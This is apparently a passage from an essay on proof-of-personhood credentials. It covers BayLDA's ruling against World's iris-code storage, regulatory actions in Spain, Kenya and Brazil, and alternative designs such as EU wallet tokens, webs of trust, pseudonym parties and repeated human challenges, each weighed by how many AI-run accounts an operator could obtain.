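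In its decision, BayLDA wrote that the reward, the permanent storage and the lack of a deletion option together gave the impression that World wanted to buy people's iris codes, and it counted this against the fairness of the whole arrangement. It did not rule that payment makes consent invalid, and it left the validity of consent to the scan itself to separate proceedings.

The decision reprimands World for storing iris codes in plain form for almost ten months. It also orders World to:

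- erase the iris codes and split records collected through its European subsidiary between 24 July 2023 and 13 December 2024;
- obtain explicit consent for storing and comparing such data in future;
- give users a way to have their data deleted;
- stop the storage and comparison until it has arranged both.

World told BayLDA that it would appeal, and the deadlines start running only once the decision is final. World faces a €50,000 penalty for each main order it disobeys, a small sum for a project that has raised $52 million from a single token sale. BayLDA reserved the right to impose separate fines.

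Consent doesn't solve the deletion problem, because people can withdraw it at any time. An issuer that follows this ruling has to accept that some members will leave and return as new people, and design its waiting periods and ban checks accordingly.

### Whether pieces of an iris code are personal data

In May 2024, World split its stored iris codes into pieces held by a subsidiary of the World Foundation (then called the Worldcoin Foundation) and the German arm of Tools for Humanity. World argued that the pieces were anonymous because the Foundation could no longer recombine them or identify anyone.

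BayLDA disagreed, partly because of who held the pieces. Both companies had to follow the Foundation's instructions, and both kept their pieces in Amazon's cloud. The contracts included a penalty for recombining the pieces, but the Foundation could waive it. According to World's own sketch of this first version, both companies also received each newcomer's iris code in plain form and split it only after the search.

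The regulator also argues that it makes no sense to call the pieces unconnected to anyone, because the system uses them every day to recognise people who have enrolled before. This argument applies whoever holds the pieces, and even if nobody can put them back together.

Damien Kieran, the chief privacy officer of Tools for Humanity, gave World's main replies. Biometric Update's *World does not comply with GDPR says German regulator* reports his view that the decision concerns discontinued processes, and that World now splits each code into three pieces. This is a fair answer to the reprimand for plain storage, but the deletion orders expressly cover split records too. Kieran also told Euronews (2024) that without a clear definition of anonymisation "we lose perhaps our most powerful tool" for protecting privacy.

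That complaint has some merit. If the law treated split and plain records identically, a company would have less reason to pay for splitting them. But the law doesn't treat them quite identically, because BayLDA accepted that splitting may improve security and reprimanded World for the period before it split its records.

World's position on control is stronger now that independent universities and an engineering company hold the pieces, as they have since 2025. BayLDA left open whether its conclusion would change if an independent party processed some of the pieces on its own authority. But this arrangement does not answer the argument from purpose, which is stronger. If an issuer can turn Ana away because she has been there before, it has kept something about her, and it would be odd if she had no rights over a record used to exclude her.

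On 30 September 2026, an American judge took a similarly broad view of encrypted data, ruling that encrypted faceprints in the cloud still count as Apple's under Illinois's biometric privacy law (Rijo, 2026, *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos*). The faceprints are lists of 128 numbers that Apple's Photos software computes. The ruling lets the suit continue without one of its three classes of plaintiffs, but doesn't settle whether Apple broke the law.

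World also disputed that an iris code could be traced back to a person, since making one requires an Orb with infrared cameras and World's own algorithm. The regulator answered that good enough ordinary photographs could be used instead, but it reports no test of this, and World may well be right about most photographs. This disagreement doesn't change the outcome, because World can make iris codes with its own Orbs.

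### Spain, Kenya and Brazil

By March 2024, about 400,000 people in Spain had given World their iris scans in return for cryptocurrency worth around $80, according to Biometric Update's *Worldcoin fights Spanish regulator's ban in court*. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, had just ordered World to stop. World challenged the ban and accused the regulator of not complying with EU law, since Bavaria was already investigating. World later agreed to stay out of Spain for the time being, according to the AEPD's *Worldcoin commits to stop its activity in Spain*.

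The AEPD has also been strict with other identity companies. It fined Yoti €950,000 over its use of biometrics, and Yoti halted its digital identity app in Spain on 10 September 2026. Existing users keep the app without updates, and a court appeal could bring it back to the app stores (Rijo, 2026, *Yoti halts its Digital ID app in Spain on September 10*). A platform that relied on one such issuer could not accept new users in the country.

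In Kenya, the authorities first wanted the data kept as evidence for an investigation, which is another reason to keep templates that their owners may want erased. High Court papers from January 2024, published by Kenya Law, record a dispute over an order to preserve the data. The companies replied that they had stopped operating there and that the data was in no danger of deletion or loss. A marketing agency said its job had been to recruit agents who signed people up in malls and other public places. In May 2025 the High Court ruled against the project, finding that the companies had not carried out an adequate impact assessment and had used cryptocurrency to induce consent. It ordered them to delete the data.

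In January 2025, Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, ordered World to stop offering money for iris scans because payment could interfere with free consent, especially among people in need.

Regulators agree more about storing data without consent than about paying people to enrol. Bavaria treated the reward as one of several signs of unfairness, while in Kenya and Brazil it was central to the objections. World has since been winding down token rewards, which should ease the objection to payment, but people then need another reason to enrol. If they enrol because a bank or an employer demands a World ID, their consent may be no freer than when they were offered $80.

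### People whom the scanner turns away

Some people can't give an iris template, for example because they were born without irises or have an injury that hides them. World ID users must also confirm that they are at least 18, so a platform with teenage members can't require an Orb scan from everybody.

Liveness checks turn away more people. In the US government's test, the product that accepted no fakes rejected 6 percent of honest people. At that rate, 60,000 of a million honest people would fail on the first attempt. Many would pass on the second, but a person whose face or camera the software handles badly might fail every time.

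Deduplication can also refuse an honest newcomer as a duplicate. This risk may differ between ethnic groups, because Daugman's entropy figures for them range from 225 to 265 bits. Suppose an issuer with 18 million members compares one eye per person at a 28 percent threshold. It would wrongly refuse about 1 newcomer in 720 if everyone's irises had 225 bits of entropy, and about 1 in 42,000 if they had 265. Requiring both eyes to match before refusing someone would make both rates tiny, but it would also make cheating easier.

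BayLDA warned that being wrongly refused a World ID could become a serious social and economic disadvantage if many services came to require one. The system's privacy protections make such mistakes hard to correct. Someone wrongly refused can't prove that they have never enrolled, and the issuer can't look up whose record they matched, because the search returns only one bit.

Staff could still handle an appeal by taking fresh scans and repeating the search with a threshold of 30 percent. Two scans of the same eye typically differ in about 20 percent of their bits, while a false match would usually fall just under the original threshold of, say, 38 percent. A genuine duplicate would therefore nearly always match again, and a stranger almost never would. Staff would have to insist on clear scans, because someone who had already enrolled could otherwise avoid a match by squinting.

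None of this helps someone who can't be scanned or doesn't want to be. They need an issuer that works in some other way.

### Anonymous tokens from a state identity wallet

EU countries already issue identity data that is supposed to exist only once per person, and every member state must offer residents a digital wallet for it by December 2026. Porcelli's proposal, the Clear Human Web, uses these wallets.

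1. Once per period, Ana's browser asks an issuer for tokens. Her wallet proves that it holds state-issued identity data without revealing her name or birth date, and supplies a pseudonym that it uses only with this issuer.
2. The issuer checks that the data is valid and blind-signs *k* tokens.
3. When Ana visits a participating site, the site names the issuers it accepts, and her browser spends a token.
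4. The site checks the signature and that it hasn't seen the token before. It then opens a session, in which she can read as much as the site's rate limit allows.

Porcelli reads EU rules as requiring only the issuer to register with the authorities, because only the issuer deals with the wallet. A small website can join by putting a checking program in front of its pages. The publisher also needs a proof, so an issuer blind-signs the site's domain name to show readers that a person vouches for the site. Search engines and other declared crawlers can identify themselves and enter separately if the site wants them.

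The site learns only that someone has a valid token. The issuer can't recognise the tokens it signed, but it knows how often each pseudonym collects them. If the state runs the issuer or obtains its records, it can learn which citizens hold tokens and how often they collect more, though not where they use them. The state can also shut a person out by revoking their identity data. Tokens already on the phone then work until the period ends, but the issuer refuses to sign new ones.

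The limit per person is much looser than with nullifiers. Each session uses a token, so the issuer has to set *k* well above what ordinary reading requires. If *k* is 100, Ana can appear as 100 different visitors on one forum in the same period, or as 300 if the forum accepts three such issuers. An operator with 10,000 agents and one accepted issuer would need only 100 people. Today's wallets don't limit pseudonyms, so one person could supply all 10,000 agents by using 100 pseudonyms in turn. The forum also can't ban anyone permanently, because the person's next token looks like a new visitor.

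Porcelli also describes an ideal version with no tokens, in which the wallet gives each person a single lasting pseudonym per site and period. That would restore the limit of one per person, but no wallet offers the necessary features yet.

This design spares people a new scan, but it still depends on the central identity record that the state already keeps. European identity cards contain a facial image and fingerprints. The state also avoids the deletion conflict, because the right to erasure has an exception for data that a law requires someone to process. BayLDA found no such law for World's iris codes, but governments can write one for their own registers. People without a European wallet, including those with no official identity document, need another way to prove personhood.

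### Webs of trust

In a web of trust, existing members vouch for newcomers they know. Douceur objected that fake identities can vouch for more fakes. Designs such as SybilGuard, which Porcelli cites as the decentralised route, try to address this by examining the whole network of relationships.

If an operator creates 10,000 fake members who all vouch for one another, they form a dense cluster with only a few links to honest members, because each of those links requires an honest person to make a mistake or take a bribe. Software can look for this bottleneck and limit the number of fakes it admits in proportion to the number of links. If each link lets in ten fakes, the operator needs 1,000 links to get all 10,000 admitted.

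Vouching was a better defence when making a friend took a person's time. An AI agent can now keep one persona for months and befriend strangers while thousands of others do the same, so vouching for people known only online will become less reliable. Members could agree to vouch only for people they have met in person, which keeps out agents but slows the network's growth.

A web of trust needs no scans or state documents, but it creates a record of who knows whom, which may be just as sensitive for a dissident. It also shuts out people who know no members. It is poor at detecting one person who joins twice, since her colleagues could vouch for her under one name and her cousins under another without either group noticing.

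### Pseudonym parties

The pseudonym parties that Borge and colleagues proposed avoid the deletion conflict. A biometric issuer needs a record to catch repeat enrolments because people enrol on different days. At a party, everyone is in the room at the same time and nobody can be in two places at once, so an ink stamp is enough to prevent a second registration. Once the stamps wash off, no record of anybody's body remains, and the list of keys doesn't show whose they are.

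This works across several cities only if all the parties close their doors at the same moment, since otherwise someone could attend two. The organisers must not add keys for people who weren't there. Attendees can check this by comparing the number of people in the room with the published list, but they can't check the count in another city, so each party needs witnesses whom the others trust.

The keys also have to expire. If parties take place once a year and old keys remain valid, a person who has attended five has five identities. People therefore have to keep attending, which is hard for anyone who is ill, works shifts, cares for others or lives far from a venue. Ford prefers this approach to biometrics because it collects much less data, but excluding people who can't attend on a particular afternoon isn't obviously fairer than excluding people whom a scanner misreads.

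AI agents can't attend, so an operator with 10,000 of them would have to pay 10,000 people to come to every party and hand over their keys. Idena's paid test-takers suggest that some people would do it, but travelling to a venue takes longer than solving puzzles at home, so the price should be higher.

### Repeated human challenges

The Human Challenge Oracle, proposed by Maleki and colleagues, checks people continually instead of enrolling them once. In each time window, the user of every account must solve a new puzzle within seconds. Cryptography ties each puzzle to its account and window, so nobody can solve puzzles in advance or reuse an answer.

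If one person can solve at most τ puzzles per window, an operator with *m* people can keep at most *m* × τ accounts active. The operator must pay those people again in every window. The system stores nothing about anyone's body or name, so there is no template to delete.

Maleki and colleagues treat τ as a small constant, but whether the limit is useful depends on its size. If a puzzle takes ten seconds and members can request theirs at any time of day, one worker can solve 2,880 in an eight-hour shift. Four workers could then keep all 10,000 agents active for about $23 a day at Indonesia's median wage. The operator would need 10,000 workers only if everyone had to answer at the same moment, which would also require honest members to be online then.

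The proof also depends on software failing nearly every time and treats the few successes as negligible, but they matter if new accounts are free. If software solves 1 percent of the puzzles, an operator who registers a million accounts will have about 10,000 active in each window without paying anybody. The platform could close every account that misses a window, but if honest people fail 2 percent of weekly puzzles, 65 percent of them would lose their accounts within a year.

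In a first small study, Maleki and colleagues found that people solved such puzzles within seconds while automated systems struggled under the same time limits. They propose changing the puzzles as AI improves, and compare their assumption that this gap will last to the hardness assumptions of cryptography. That comparison is too generous, because Porcelli cites a program that passes every challenge of a widely used CAPTCHA with no more attempts than a person needs, and research in which an adaptive solver caught up with each new defence within months. Meanwhile, the puzzles have become harder for people. Anyone who sees poorly or reacts slowly would face the same obstacle in every window, so this is the most likely of the four alternatives to shut out people while letting in AI.

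### Choosing among them

Pseudonym parties and repeated challenges need no central identity record. A web of trust can also work without one, but it produces a map of people's relationships. With the wallet, the state keeps the record.

| Basis for counting people | What stays on record | Who can shut a person out | What an operator needs for 10,000 accounts on one site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biometric issuer | Protected templates | The issuer | 10,000 people's credentials, or fakes that pass the scanner |
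| State wallet with tokens | The state's register, and the issuer's count for each pseudonym | The state or the issuer | 10,000/*k* people once wallets limit pseudonyms, but only one today |
| Web of trust | Who vouches for whom | Other members | Enough links to honest members |
| Pseudonym party | A list of keys | The organisers | 10,000 attendees at every party |
| Repeated challenges | Nothing about the person | Whoever sets the puzzles | A few workers, or software that solves the puzzles |

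Potential users of these systems don't necessarily want to avoid biometrics or the state. In 2025, Ayae Ide and Tanusree Sharma interviewed 23 people in the United States and the EU about personhood credentials. Participants' suggestions included regular biometric checks, credentials that expire, interactive tests of humanity and government supervision of the issuing system. The sample is too small to show how common these wishes are, but it gives designers a reason not to assume that people will most trust the system that keeps the smallest record.

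A platform could accept several kinds of issuer and let people choose, which would help people excluded by any one of them. But this would weaken the limit on enrolments per person, because one person could enrol in several ways and an operator could choose the cheapest.
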